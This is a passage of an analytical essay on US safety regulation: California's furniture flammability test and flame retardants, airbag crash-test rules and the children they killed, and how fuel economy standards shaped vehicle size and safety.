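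Burn-care and fire-safety groups mostly opposed the change too. The American Burn Association argued that the number of emergency visits might be as high as 4,000 a year. The Commission replied that the study behind this figure counted all burns, including those unrelated to clothing. A foundation run by the National Fire Protection Association feared that cheaper cotton sleepwear would reach poorer families, whose homes have more fires. The Commission answered that discount shops already sold cotton underwear for less than flame-resistant pyjamas, and that it had received no reports of burns from the garments it had stopped policing. Three years without a report is somewhat reassuring, but with only about 90 sleepwear burns a year nationally, a small increase would be hard to detect.

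Moore would have preferred an amendment that expired unless the injury data supported it, but he found no legal way to write one. He also wanted a visible label. The 1994 proposal had required a warning that the garment was not flame resistant, but manufacturers found it too long and too negative, and the final rule relied on an information campaign instead.

### California's furniture test

Chlorinated Tris was later used again, this time in sofas. In 1972 California's legislature ordered a state bureau to set a flammability standard for upholstered furniture. The standard, Technical Bulletin 117, took effect in 1975. Its main test exposed the filling to a small open flame for 12 seconds. Like the sleepwear standard, it let manufacturers choose how to pass, and most of them used polyurethane foam treated with flame retardants. They sold the same furniture in other states because California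 was a large market.

The legislature soon noticed one omission. In 1975 it passed an urgent law letting the bureau exempt items that posed no serious fire hazard, because the original law had burdened their manufacturers needlessly. But many baby products still counted as furniture. According to Retro Report, a 2011 study of 101 such products found chlorinated Tris in 36. The Green Science Policy Institute's *Flame Retardant Chemicals in Baby Products* (2011) reported that 75 per cent contained "toxic or untested" retardants, but this figure is less informative because it combines chemicals known to be harmful with chemicals nobody had tested. Blum, who runs the institute, had learned in 2006 that chlorinated Tris was back in use, when a furniture maker asked her about it.

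Flame retardants escaped from the foam, and researchers found them in house dust, rivers and breast milk. Linda Birnbaum, then the US government's leading toxicologist, told Retro Report that children exposed to them had lower IQs and more trouble learning. Studies of exposed children can't easily separate the effects of the chemicals from those of other differences between households, but experiments on baby mice had also found that one group of retardants, the PBDEs, affected learning and memory. The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, replied that most of the evidence concerned products no longer on the market.

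Tris-treated pyjamas had a plausible benefit to weigh against the risk, but the evidence that treated foam protected anybody was poor. The Bureau of Electronic and Appliance Repair, Home Furnishings and Thermal Insulation eventually conceded this in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2013). In a real fire the cover fabric burns first, so the foam is exposed to a much larger flame than in the test. The National Bureau of Standards found no significant difference between untreated foam and foam made to pass the test, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission got similar results. The Commission also found that lightly treated foam made the damage from a smouldering cigarette worse.

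The industry maintained that retardants delayed a fire by half a minute or more, and pointed out that reported home fires had halved since retardants were introduced. But over the same period fewer people smoked, more homes had smoke alarms, and manufacturers introduced self-extinguishing cigarettes. Comparing California with states that had no such standard would mean little, because so much furniture in those states contained the same foam.

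### From open flames to smouldering

Mark Leno, a California legislator, introduced about five bills on the subject, and all failed after heavy industry lobbying. In 2012 the Chicago Tribune reported that Citizens for Fire Safety, a group campaigning to keep the test, was a front for the three largest makers of flame retardants. That June, Governor Jerry Brown told the bureau to review the standard in order to reduce toxic retardants, according to the trade magazine Nonwovens Industry.

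The revised standard, TB 117-2013, dropped the open-flame test. A technician now places a lit cigarette on a small mock-up of a seat and measures how far the charring spreads. The bureau chose this test because smoking materials caused an estimated 44 of the about 50 deaths a year from upholstered-furniture fires in California, and the test assesses the cover fabric, where fires start. Manufacturers had to comply from January 2015.

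The governor had asked for fewer toxic chemicals, but the bureau's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2013) calls any health benefit from using fewer retardants "ancillary" and not the purpose of the change. When members of the public asked the bureau to ban the chemicals, it answered that it did not regulate chemicals and that many manufacturers would probably stop using them once they no longer had to pass an open-flame test. Like the old standard, the new one doesn't measure these chemicals. It removes the main reason to use them, but manufacturers may still buy treated foam if they prefer it.

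The Vinyl Institute (2014), the vinyl industry's trade association, argued that California had lowered fire safety and had given false reasons for doing so, including the claim that flame retardants are toxic. Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing company, wanted an open-flame test alongside the smoulder test, because a fire barrier between the cover and untreated foam had delayed flashover, when a whole room ignites, to more than 20 minutes. The bureau replied that smouldering was the main cause of deaths, and promised a two-year study of such barriers.

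The objection has some merit. The six or so deaths a year that did not involve smoking occurred while the open-flame test was in force, so we can't tell from them how many deaths the test prevented. The foam studies suggest that it prevented few, and California probably gave up little by dropping it. But the barrier result suggests that a better open-flame test, applied to the whole seat, might have protected people without the chemicals.

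Congress made the California standard national in December 2020, in a COVID-19 relief law. The furniture makers' association AHFA says it drafted the provisions in 2017. Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Standard for the Flammability of Upholstered Furniture* (2021), new upholstered furniture in the United States has had to pass the smoulder test since 25 June 2021. The Commission estimated that up to 95 per cent of furniture on the market already passed, and it withdrew its own 2008 proposal. *CPSC’s New Standard on the Flammability of Upholstered Furniture Now Effective* (2021), a note by the law firm Foley & Lardner, reports that comments on the new rule ranged from total support to complete criticism.

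The federal law generally stops states from setting their own furniture fire tests, so a state could not simply bring back the open-flame test. It still lets states regulate the health risks of furniture. California also requires a label stating whether furniture contains added flame retardants, and parents buying pyjamas in 1977 had no such label.

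## Airbags and the crash-test dummies they were tested on

Manufacturers added Tris to pyjamas to pass a test. With airbags, the safety device itself killed people, mostly children, whom the test did not represent.

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208 is the US rule on protecting car occupants in a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began work on an airbag requirement in 1969 because few people wore seat belts and airbags protect people who don't buckle up. *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation* (Peck, 1972), an appeals court ruling on an early version of the requirement, reports that 20 to 30 per cent of people used a lap belt and at most 5 per cent used a lap and shoulder belt together.

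After years of lawsuits and reversals, the Department of Transportation decided in 1984 that new cars must protect people in the front seats automatically, starting with some 1987 models. Manufacturers could choose between airbags and seat belts that required no action by the wearer. Buyers preferred airbags, and in 1991 Congress required them in all new cars from the 1998 model year and in light trucks a year later.

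To comply with Standard 208, a manufacturer had to show that a dummy the size of an average man would avoid serious injury, both with and without a seat belt, when the car hit a rigid wall at up to 30 mph. Because this was a performance standard, the manufacturer decided how fast and how hard the bag inflated, and in which direction.

### How an airbag kills someone close to it

When a car hits a rigid wall, the passenger compartment stops abruptly, but anyone without a seat belt keeps moving at up to the car's original speed. The airbag must inflate before that person's head and chest reach the steering wheel or dashboard, and it must push back hard enough to stop a 172-pound man. A seat belt helps stop the person, which makes the belted test easier to pass at the same speed. Manufacturers therefore designed their airbags around the unbelted test and used the belted one only to check for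 anomalies, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), the rule that later overhauled the standard.

An airbag pushes hardest as it begins to inflate. Someone sitting well back meets a bag that has already filled, but if someone is right up against it, the cover can hit them as the bag bursts out, or the fabric can mould itself to their body and then spring out to its full shape. Early bags typically inflated with the same force in every crash, so a bag built for a 30 mph impact hit a child just as hard in a minor one. Most of the deaths that investigators traced to airbags happened in fairly low-speed crashes that the victims would probably have survived without the bag.

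A rear-facing infant seat in the front of the car puts the baby's head very close to the passenger airbag. Older children usually ended up that close because they were unbelted and the driver's braking before the crash sent them forward onto the dashboard. The crash test included neither infant seats nor braking. The dummy's seat was halfway along its track, and the dummy had hardly moved when the bag inflated. The pass criteria also didn't cover neck injuries, although the children died of head or neck injuries. A bag that met every requirement could still kill a child leaning on the dashboard.

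### Lives saved and lives lost

NHTSA estimated that between 1986 and 1 March 2000 airbags saved 5,303 people in front seats, 72 per cent of whom were not wearing seat belts. By 1 April 2000 its investigators had confirmed that airbags had killed 158 people: 92 children, 60 drivers and 6 adult passengers. The investigators were still examining another 38 deaths.

Airbags saved about 75 drivers for every driver they killed, but only about eight front-seat passengers for every passenger they killed. These ratios are rough because the agency estimated the lives saved by comparing death rates in cars with and without airbags, but counted the deaths airbags caused one by one. In *Safety Sells*, a history of airbag regulation, Albaum (2005) reports that investigators concentrated on low-speed crashes, so they may have missed some people whom airbags killed in faster ones.

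Eighteen of the children were infants in rear-facing seats. Nearly all of the 74 older children were unrestrained, which made it easy to blame their parents. The National Academies' *Expanding Airbags amid Public Outcry* (2026), a case study told from the viewpoint of Ricardo Martinez, who took over NHTSA in 1994, reports that the agency at first attributed the deaths to missing seat belts. It had to drop this explanation when belted children died too. The explanation was weak anyway, because the government had wanted airbags for the many people who didn't wear seat belts and should have expected some of them to be children.

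### The 1972 ruling on objective tests

By law, US vehicle safety standards must be practicable, meet the need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". Chrysler and other manufacturers challenged an early version of the airbag requirement, and in December 1972 a federal appeals court upheld most of it but struck down the specifications for the test dummy. Writing for the majority, Judge Peck took "objective" to mean that a test must give identical results under identical conditions, and that passing must depend on instrument readings rather than people's opinions. The dummy's specifications were too loose to ensure identical results, because one laboratory could build it with a stiff neck and another with a flexible one, and they would measure different forces on its head.

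A test can be objective in this sense and still be unrealistic. The manufacturers had also argued that the dummy poorly predicted what happens to a human body, but the court had already rejected the dummy and did not decide that point.

The ruling probably narrowed what the agency could test. NHTSA had put an unfinished adult dummy into the standard and promised to improve it later. After 1972 it could not do the same with a child dummy, because it first needed complete specifications, which take time to develop. As late as 2000, NHTSA had no suitable dummy for children aged 7 to 12. The dissenting judge, William Miller, would have given the agency more leeway. According to Albaum, he thought that a standard only had to be measurable and that manufacturers could work out the precise measurements themselves.

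But the court did not limit the agency to one size of dummy, and it pointed out that the agency had the power to specify an adequate one. The ruling may explain a delay of some years, but not why the 1984 rule, twelve years later, still relied only on a dummy the size of an average man.

### What regulators knew before the 1990s

Researchers had identified the danger to children before airbags were mandatory. In 1971 General Motors told the agency that it needed more time to solve problems raised by tests on baboons. Albaum describes these tests, which GM sponsored at Wayne State University. The researchers used baboons in place of small children and found that an inflating bag could seriously injure or kill an animal tied out of the normal seating position.

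GM's engineers presented this result at a conference in May 1972, where they also reported a possible solution. They had varied the rate of inflation, used porous fabric and unrolled the bag from the lower dashboard, and got good results with dummies representing three-year-olds, both sitting and standing. The court that ruled on the dummy later that year also knew of the problem. Peck noted that Eaton, an airbag developer, expected that it would soon solve the problem of a child standing near the dashboard.

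The table's entries come from two appendices to the 2000 rule, one on the history of the standard and the other on how regulators responded to the risks of airbags.

| Year | What regulators did about people too close to the bag |
|---|---|
| 1977 | The Department of Transportation discussed the risk in its rule requiring automatic protection. |
| 1981 | Minicars, a research contractor for NHTSA, reported that it had built and tested devices, including two-stage inflators, that avoided harming children out of position. |
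| 1984 | The Department listed technical remedies but required none of them. It said it could not be certain that an airbag would never injure or kill a child. |
| 1987 | Ford warned that passenger airbags could endanger standing children. NHTSA gave manufacturers more time to develop them. |
| 1991 | NHTSA warned parents not to put rear-facing seats in front of an airbag. No infant had yet been hurt. |

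Regulators did consider the danger to children. In 1984 the Department cited the lack of experience with remedies as one reason for not making airbags compulsory. But it then let manufacturers decide whether to use the remedies, and using them did not help a car pass the test. A car could pass with or without an inflator that was safer for children, much as pyjamas could pass with or without Tris. Most of the remedies did not appear in new cars until the late 1990s.

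Regulators had therefore discounted the goal more than they had forgotten it. They treated the danger as a problem that engineers could solve, and they assumed that manufacturers would do so without requiring it. When Congress required airbags in 1991, it removed the caution in the 1984 decision. The rule that followed in 1993 added warning labels but no test with a child dummy.

NHTSA compiled the history in 2000, after years of public criticism, and had an interest in showing that it had paid attention. But the history also reflects badly on the agency, because it shows how long NHTSA had known about the danger without testing for it. Manufacturers share the responsibility. Albaum points out that they cited the danger to children when arguing against airbags, and more than once withdrew the objection, saying that solutions existed. He is not neutral, because he served on the board of the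 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group that campaigned for airbags.

### Warnings and switches

The agency first tried to change people's behavior through warnings. From 1993, it required new cars with airbags to carry a label on the sun visor warning against putting rear-facing child seats in front. In 1995, after several children had died, it extended its warnings to cover older children and unbelted adults.

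In 1996 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed a stronger label warning that an airbag might kill unbelted children and infants in rear-facing seats. A group that included parents of children killed by airbags wanted a more direct statement covering all children. Officials feared that this would frighten people away from airbags altogether, according to the National Academies, but they eventually agreed to the wording "Children can be killed or seriously injured by the airbag."

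On-off switches for passenger airbags raised a similar worry, because a parent who turned off the airbag for a child could forget to turn it back on for an adult. In 1995 the agency let manufacturers install a switch in vehicles where a rear-facing child seat would fit only in the front. In 1997 it let owners apply to have a switch added if someone in the car was at particular risk. Because drivers might forget to turn the airbag back on, owners had to explain why they needed the switch.

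### The sled test and weaker bags

In March 1997 NHTSA gave manufacturers an easier alternative to the unbelted barrier crash, a test in which the car sits on a sled that accelerates sharply backwards, so the dummy lurches forward inside it. The car doesn't hit anything, and the tester fires the airbag at a preset moment. NHTSA considered the test roughly equivalent to a 22 mph crash into a barrier.

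The sled test let manufacturers weaken their bags without waiting for new sensors and inflators. The agency accepted that weaker bags might protect unbelted adults and teenagers less well. Judge Tatel (2004), in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, quotes the agency's reason, that it was "not acceptable that a safety device cause a significant number of fatalities" in crashes that people would otherwise have survived.

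Pressure in the airbags rose more slowly in 1998 models than in 1997 models, on average by about 22 per cent in the driver's bag and about 14 per cent in the passenger's. Over the 1990s many manufacturers had also set the driver's bag deeper in the steering wheel and changed how they folded and tethered the fabric. When NHTSA tested cars with the new bags in the old 30 mph unbelted test, the vast majority still passed with the male dummy, by about the same margin as before.

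The old test had therefore never required bags as dangerous as the early ones. Manufacturers had a straightforward way to pass, which was to inflate the bag very hard, and the test gave them no reason to look for a gentler one.

### How much of the improvement came from behaviour

In their first 27 months on the road, 1998 models had 0.48 airbag deaths per million registered vehicles, 66 per cent below the average of 1.43 for 1996 and 1997 models over the same length of time. NHTSA attributed the fall partly to the new designs and partly to changes in behaviour, but did not estimate how much each contributed. Its records of fatal crashes show that in cars with passenger airbags, the share of infants and toddlers riding in the back rose from about 70 per cent in 1995 to about 90 per cent in 1999.

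The share riding in front fell by two-thirds, but the difference between the older and newer models was smaller because they were on the road at overlapping times. If the shift to the back seat was steady and each model year went on sale in the autumn, about 20 per cent of young children would have been in front midway through the older models' 27 months, and about 13 per cent midway through the newer models'. This fall of about a third would account for roughly half of the improvement among the youngest children. The calculation leaves out older children, drivers who moved their seats back and people who started wearing seat belts, so behaviour could have contributed more or less than this overall.

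A chart published by the National Academies also suggests that the sled test explains only part of the fall in airbag deaths. It shows about 0.78 airbag deaths per million registered vehicle years for 1995 models and about 0.23 for 1997 models, most of which manufacturers had designed and built before the sled test was available. Some manufacturers had already begun to weaken their bags, but the 1995 models had also spent longer on the road before most parents heard the warnings. The rate was close to zero for 1999 models, which came out several years before manufacturers had to meet the agency's next set of tests.

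### Tests with children and a small woman

In 1998 Congress ordered the agency to improve protection for people of different sizes, with and without seat belts, while minimising the danger from airbags. This put into law the goal that the original test had left out.

The agency's rule of May 2000 added dummies representing a one-year-old, a three-year-old, a six-year-old and a woman weighing 110 pounds. The woman's size is at the fifth percentile, so about 95 per cent of women are larger. Manufacturers had to make a growing share of their vehicles comply with the rule between September 2003 and August 2006.

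The rule lets manufacturers protect children with a passenger airbag that switches itself off, for example when a sensor in the seat detects a child's weight. Testers check this with dummies in child seats and with unrestrained dummies sitting, kneeling, standing or lying on the seat. Manufacturers can instead make the bag inflate gently, which testers check by placing a child dummy against the dashboard, firing the bag and measuring the forces. They do the same on the driver's side with the small female dummy against the steering wheel.

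The crash tests also use the dummy representing a small woman, with its seat as far forward as it will go. The rule added a limit on neck injury and tightened the limit on how far the chest may compress. In one of the new tests, only one side of the car's front end hits a barrier that crumples. Sensors may react late to this softer impact, in which case the airbag inflates after an unbelted person has moved into its path.

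The rule also raised the maximum speed of the belted test with the average-man dummy to 35 mph, a change phased in from 2007. The unbelted test had a lower maximum speed, so designers now had to consider belted and unbelted people separately.

NHTSA estimated that sensors and gentler inflation could have prevented 95 per cent of the known airbag deaths in low-speed crashes if they had been completely reliable, though it did not claim that real systems would be. It also left the small-woman dummy out of the 35 mph test because it had little information about whether cars could pass with it.

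### The dispute over 25 or 30 mph

The rule replaced the sled test with an unbelted crash into a barrier, and the agency had to choose the speed. A crash at 30 mph involves 44 per cent more energy than one at 25 mph, because energy rises with the square of speed. Public Citizen and other consumer and safety groups wanted 30 mph. The agency had also leaned towards 30, and its draft started at 25 mph and moved to 30 in a second stage. It estimated that if manufacturers built bags that only just passed at 25 mph, between 248 and 413 more people could die each year.

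Vehicle manufacturers, airbag suppliers, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, wanted a 25 mph test. They feared that a 30 mph test would lead some manufacturers to make their airbags more powerful again.

The small female dummy made this fear more plausible. A manufacturer with a two-stage inflator would want a gentle first stage, in case a child was close to the bag, and a stronger second stage for severe crashes. But a small woman with her seat all the way forward needs the bag very quickly. To protect her at 30 mph, the manufacturer might have to speed up the first stage, which would make it more dangerous to the child. Tatel notes that more than half the vehicles in the agency's own unbelted tests at 30 mph failed to meet the new injury limits for the small woman. The agency thought that better folding,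 deeper mounting and new sensors would eventually solve this without extra power, but it could not predict when.

It chose 25 mph as an interim speed and planned to collect more data before making a final decision. Given the uncertainty, it preferred to err on the side of protecting the people airbags had been killing.

Much of the disagreement concerned how manufacturers would behave. The estimate of hundreds of extra deaths assumes that they would do no more than the test required. The agency expected them to do more. Making bags that barely passed would save them almost no money, and the belted tests at 35 mph gave them a reason to keep their bags effective. They had also kept their bags more powerful than necessary when the sled test allowed them to reduce the power. That is good evidence, but it comes from only a few model years, when the public was paying close attention to airbags.

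The consumer groups Public Citizen and the Center for Auto Safety sued, arguing that the new test did not "improve" protection, as Congress had required, because airbags already on the road could pass at 30 mph. The court rejected the challenge in July 2004. Judge Tatel held that the agency could reasonably compare the new test with the sled test, which was the legal requirement when Congress acted, and that a 25 mph barrier crash was stricter. He also found the agency's prediction about manufacturers reasonable. The court was deciding whether the agency had explained its choice, not which speed was safer, and Tatel allowed that the evidence might also have supported 30 mph.

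In 1984, regulators relied on remedies that they did not require. In 2000, they published estimates of the possible downsides of the lower test speed, set out the arguments on both sides, and made a trade-off that others could challenge in court.

### Larger women and people outside the car

The only adult female dummy in the 2000 rule represents a very small woman, at the fifth percentile, and so does NHTSA's newer female dummy, the THOR-05F. Testing with a dummy of this size and one of an average man relies on the assumption that a car that protects both will protect everyone in between. This is reasonable where weight and distance from the airbag matter most, but less convincing if an average-sized woman's body responds to a crash differently from both dummies. The tests would not reveal such a difference.

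Standard 208 measures injuries only to people inside the car. On 18 September 2026 NHTSA published its first assessments of how well cars protect pedestrians, as part of its ratings of new models. The tests measure the risk to children's and adults' heads from the bonnet and windscreen, to the upper leg from the front edge of the bonnet, and to the lower limb from the bumper. According to the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, 102 models from 10 manufacturers met the criteria.

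The figure of 102 doesn't show how well new cars in general protect pedestrians, because the announcement does not give the number that failed, and a model's ratings page may also show that its results are pending or that the manufacturer did not submit any. The assessments inform buyers but are not a condition of sale, and the person who benefits from a softer bonnet is usually not the buyer. Standard 208 also omits people in other vehicles, since a crash into a fixed barrier cannot show what a heavy car does to the occupants of a lighter one.

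## US fuel economy standards, vehicle size and safety

NHTSA, the agency responsible for the airbag tests, also sets fuel economy standards for new cars. The two jobs can conflict because a lighter car burns less fuel but may protect its occupants less well when something heavier hits it.

Congress created the fuel economy programme in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, after the 1973 oil crisis, to make the country less dependent on foreign oil. Cars then averaged about 13 miles per gallon (mpg), according to the Los Angeles Times' *California leads lawsuit challenging Trump’s rollback of fuel economy rules* (2026). The Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards set an average for all the vehicles a manufacturer sells in a model year and let the manufacturer choose how to meet it. Congress set the standard for passenger cars, which rose from 18 mpg in 1978 to 27.5 in 1985.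 It let the Department of Transportation set the standard for light trucks, meaning vehicles for carrying cargo or driving off-road. That standard was still only 20.7 mpg when the National Research Council reviewed the programme in 2001 and 2002.

When NHTSA changes a standard, it must choose the "maximum feasible" level. The Act requires it to weigh the available technology, economic practicability, the effect of other federal vehicle standards and the country's need to conserve energy. The Act doesn't list safety, as a federal appeals court noted in *Competitive Enterprise Institute, and Consumer Alert v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1995), although NHTSA had treated safety as part of feasibility.

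### How the average works

The average is a harmonic mean. If a manufacturer makes *n*₁ vehicles rated at *m*₁ mpg, *n*₂ rated at *m*₂ mpg, and so on, then

average = (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + …) ÷ (*n*₁/*m*₁ + *n*₂/*m*₂ + …)

A company that sells one 20 mpg car and one 40 mpg car therefore averages 2 ÷ (1/20 + 1/40), which is 26.7 mpg rather than 30. If each car travels 100 miles, the first burns 5 gallons and the second 2.5, and 200 miles on 7.5 gallons is 26.7 mpg. The formula also gives the most credit for improving the least efficient models. Adding 5 mpg to the 20 mpg car raises the average to 30.8, while adding 5 mpg to the 40 mpg car raises it only to 27.7.

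This average is a sound measure of fuel burned per mile, but the company could raise it to 30 mpg by selling a second 40 mpg car, without improving either model. Small, light cars are the easiest to make fuel-efficient, so a single average rewards a manufacturer for selling more of them and for shrinking its other models.

### The 1992 ruling on smaller cars

In 1988, several carmakers and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, asked NHTSA to relax the car standard. The agency lowered it to 26.5 mpg for 1989 but left it at 27.5 mpg for 1990. The institute and another group, Consumer Alert, sued, arguing that the 27.5 mpg standard would lead carmakers to build smaller, less safe cars.

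Judge Stephen Williams wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Competitive Enterprise Institute and Consumer Alert v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1992). He broke the argument that the standard reduces safety into four steps: the standard constrains carmakers, they respond partly by making cars smaller, large cars become harder to buy, and a large car is safer than a small one, all else being equal. NHTSA accepted the last step, but Williams found that it had not coherently explained why any of the other three was false.

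The agency had pointed out that between 1982 and 1987 the average new car gained two pounds while fuel economy rose from 26.6 to 28.2 mpg. Williams answered that the agency should have compared cars' actual weight with what they would have weighed without the standard. Gasoline was getting cheaper and buyers wanted bigger cars, so without the standard cars would probably have gained much more than two pounds.

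NHTSA also argued that a buyer who couldn't find a large car would go to another manufacturer, keep an old car or buy a minivan. But minivans were exempt from the 27.5 mpg standard, so a switch to them would be another side effect of the programme. By the agency's own figures, minivans also had a death rate 25 to 33 per cent higher than large cars.

The court sent the decision back without ruling that the standard was too high. Williams said the agency could have openly judged that the fuel saved was worth a certain number of lives. He objected that it had denied there was any tradeoff, and he wanted to stop officials from "cowering behind bureaucratic mumbo-jumbo".

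Chief Judge Abner Mikva dissented, arguing that NHTSA had dealt adequately with safety and that the majority was making the agency second-guess a number Congress had chosen. NHTSA had predicted that carmakers would cover any shortfall with credits saved from earlier years, and Ford had testified that it would not change its plans for 1990 whatever the agency decided.

The agency reconsidered and kept the standard at 27.5 mpg. Quimbee's case summary, *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, reports that no manufacturer said it would change the size or weight of its vehicles if the standard were lower. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 1990 models were already on the road by the time of the court's order, and a lower standard could affect later models only by leaving manufacturers credits to use. The court upheld the agency in 1995,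 but *CEI's CAFE Litigation* (2011), the losing side's account, stresses that the judges still found the agency's handling of safety troubling.

In 1989 NHTSA answered the safety objection by saying there was no harm, so nobody at the agency had to decide how much safety to give up to save fuel. The Act made that decision easier to avoid because it listed energy as a factor but not safety.

### Estimates of the added deaths

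In 1989 Robert Crandall and John Graham, the co-editor of *Risk vs. Risk*, published an estimate of thousands of deaths a year for the cars of a single model year. The best-known later estimate is from a National Research Council committee. All but two of its members concluded that making vehicles smaller in the late 1970s and early 1980s had probably caused between 1,300 and 2,600 additional deaths in 1993.

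The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, explains that the estimate compares 1993 with what would have happened if vehicles had kept their average size and weight of 1976. It therefore covers downsizing from all causes. The committee attributed only some of the downsizing to CAFE, since fuel was expensive in the 1970s and lighter cars cost less to build. Quoting the whole range as deaths caused by the standards overstates the finding.

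The estimate also depends on how much a given loss of weight raises the risk of death, which the two dissenters disputed. Greene and Keller, in *A Dissent on Safety Issues*, pointed out that the age of drivers varies with the weight of their cars, so a comparison of light and heavy cars is partly a comparison of drivers. Small cars are also most common in dense cities, where more of the people killed are pedestrians. Greene and Keller thought better fuel economy might have had no effect on the death rate. Their colleagues were confident enough to publish a range, but they too asked NHTSA to repeat its 1997 study of vehicle size and fatality risk with newer data. The National Academies' *Federal Fuel Economy Standards Program Should Be Retooled* (2001), the press release for the report, called the subject "quite controversial among analysts".

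Weight protects the people in one vehicle at the expense of those in the other. Suppose a 3,000-pound car and a 4,000-pound car, each travelling at 30 mph, collide head-on and lock together. The lighter car's speed changes by about 34 mph and the heavier one's by about 26. If the lighter car loses 500 pounds, the figures become 37 and 23, and its occupants are worse off. If the heavier car loses 500 pounds instead, they become 32 and 28, a more even split. Greater size can protect occupants without endangering people in other vehicles, because a longer front end has more room to crumple.

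The effect of fuel economy on safety therefore depends on which vehicles lose weight and whether they also get smaller. The committee thought that the harm might disappear, or even become a benefit, if manufacturers took weight only from the heavier vehicles, particularly those over 4,000 pounds. But a standard based on a single average gave manufacturers no reason to limit weight cuts to those vehicles.

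The deaths came with a large saving in fuel. The committee estimated that without the improvement in fuel economy since the 1970s, the country would have used 2.8 million more barrels of oil a day, about 14 per cent of its consumption at the time. As with the deaths, CAFE accounts for only part of this saving.

### Cars that count as trucks

A vehicle that gets 24 mpg is 3.5 mpg below the old car standard but 3.3 mpg above the old truck standard, so whether a manufacturer complies can depend on how the vehicle is classified. The table shows a hypothetical company that sells 100,000 cars averaging 28 mpg, 100,000 trucks averaging 20.2 mpg, and 20,000 crossovers (tall passenger vehicles built much like cars) at 24 mpg.

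| How the crossovers count | Car average (standard 27.5) | Truck average (standard 20.7) |
|---|---|---|
| As cars | 27.2, fails | 20.2, fails |
| As trucks | 28.0, passes | 20.7, passes |

The company fails both standards in the first case and meets both in the second, although its vehicles and their fuel use are the same. Counting the crossovers as trucks instead of cars raises both averages because they use more fuel per mile than the company's cars and less than its trucks.

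The law defines a passenger car as a vehicle made mainly to carry up to ten people, and excludes certain vehicles designed for off-road use. NHTSA turned this definition into a checklist. A vehicle could count as a truck if it had four-wheel drive and met four out of five measures of ground clearance, such as the steepness of a slope its front bumper could clear. It could also count as a truck if it had a third row of seats and its rear seats folded away to leave a flat cargo floor. These features are proxies for off-road driving and hauling, but a designer can add them to a family car.

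By 2002 the National Research Council had concluded that the distinction between cars and trucks had broken down, first with minivans and then with sport utility vehicles (SUVs) and crossovers. In *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), its proposal for the present rule, NHTSA said that 68 per cent of new vehicles met the truck definition, but that most of these could not realistically go off-road and were of little use for moving cargo. It also blamed the separate standards for the near disappearance of the station wagon, which counted as a car.

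NHTSA claims that manufacturers add some features only to meet the definition, which would be gaming. But many families want a third row of seats, and many drivers in snowy states want four-wheel drive, so it's hard to say how much the rule caused the SUV boom and how much it made a popular product cheaper to sell. Either way, a definition meant to spare working trucks has given manufacturers a reason to make passenger vehicles less economical, because the extra height adds weight and drag.

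### Targets based on footprint

The National Research Council suggested making each vehicle's target depend on a characteristic such as its weight. NHTSA chose footprint, the area between the points where the four tyres touch the ground, which is the wheelbase multiplied by the track width. Cars and light trucks have had footprint targets, on separate curves, since model year 2011.

Each target allows a vehicle a number of gallons per mile that rises linearly with its footprint, with a fixed minimum for the smallest vehicles and a fixed maximum for the largest. NHTSA requires each manufacturer to reach an average equal to the harmonic mean of the targets for all the vehicles it sold. Two companies can therefore face different requirements in the same year.

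As an invented example, suppose the target is 40 mpg for a car of 45 square feet and 36 mpg for one of 50. A company whose two models exactly meet these targets complies whatever mix it sells. If it sells more of the small car, its average rises, but so does the average it must reach. Shrinking a car doesn't help much either, because the smaller car gets a higher target. Using lighter materials in a car of the same size still counts in full, which is a large improvement on the old incentive. If NHTSA had based the targets on weight, a lighter car would have faced a higher target, so using lighter materials would have helped less.

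However, a manufacturer can also comply by enlarging a car, which lowers its target. A car with a 108-inch wheelbase and a 60-inch track has a footprint of 45 square feet and a target of 40 mpg. If it gets 38 mpg, it doesn't comply. Lengthening the wheelbase by four inches and widening the track by 1.7 inches increases the footprint to 48 square feet and lowers the target to 37.5 mpg. The larger car complies even if the extra metal reduces its fuel economy by a few tenths of a mile per gallon, in which case it burns slightly more fuel than the original.

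Whether a manufacturer gains by enlarging a vehicle to get an easier target depends on the slope of the line relating targets to footprint, the cost of the redesign and what buyers want. NHTSA says that footprint targets had "some positive effect" against the earlier downsizing. American vehicles have grown since 2011, but that alone doesn't show that the targets overcorrected and caused the growth. Under the old single averages, new vehicles also became 20 per cent heavier after 1985 and, on average, 25 per cent quicker to reach 60 mph, while fuel economy hardly changed. Manufacturers had already met the standards and gasoline was cheap, so they used better engines to add weight and speed instead of improving fuel economy. Separating the effect of the targets from the popularity of large vehicles would require comparing how manufacturers resized similar models under different slopes.

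Footprint targets protect buyers of large cars but make average fuel economy less certain, even if no designer ever enlarges a car to get an easier target. The law used to fix the average for cars, but now NHTSA can only project it, because the average falls when people buy larger vehicles.

Other repairs had similar results. Congress gave manufacturers credits for cars that could run on either gasoline or an alternative such as ethanol, but drivers seldom used the alternative, and the credits let manufacturers sell more vehicles with poor fuel economy. The laboratory test missed the savings from some technologies, including systems that stop the engine at traffic lights, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to allow extra credit for them. NHTSA now says that this credit led manufacturers to install equipment that has uncertain benefits and that many drivers dislike.

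### The September 2026 rule

NHTSA signed a new rule on 25 September 2026. The table gives the agency's estimates of the average fuel economy that manufacturers would have to reach in model year 2031, as reported by the National Law Review (2026).

| Model year 2031 | Previous standards | New standards |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger cars | 65.8 mpg | 40.2 mpg |
| Light trucks | 45.4 mpg | 26.4 mpg |
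| All vehicles | 49.3 mpg | 34.9 mpg |

Press reports give 50.4 mpg for the previous overall figure.

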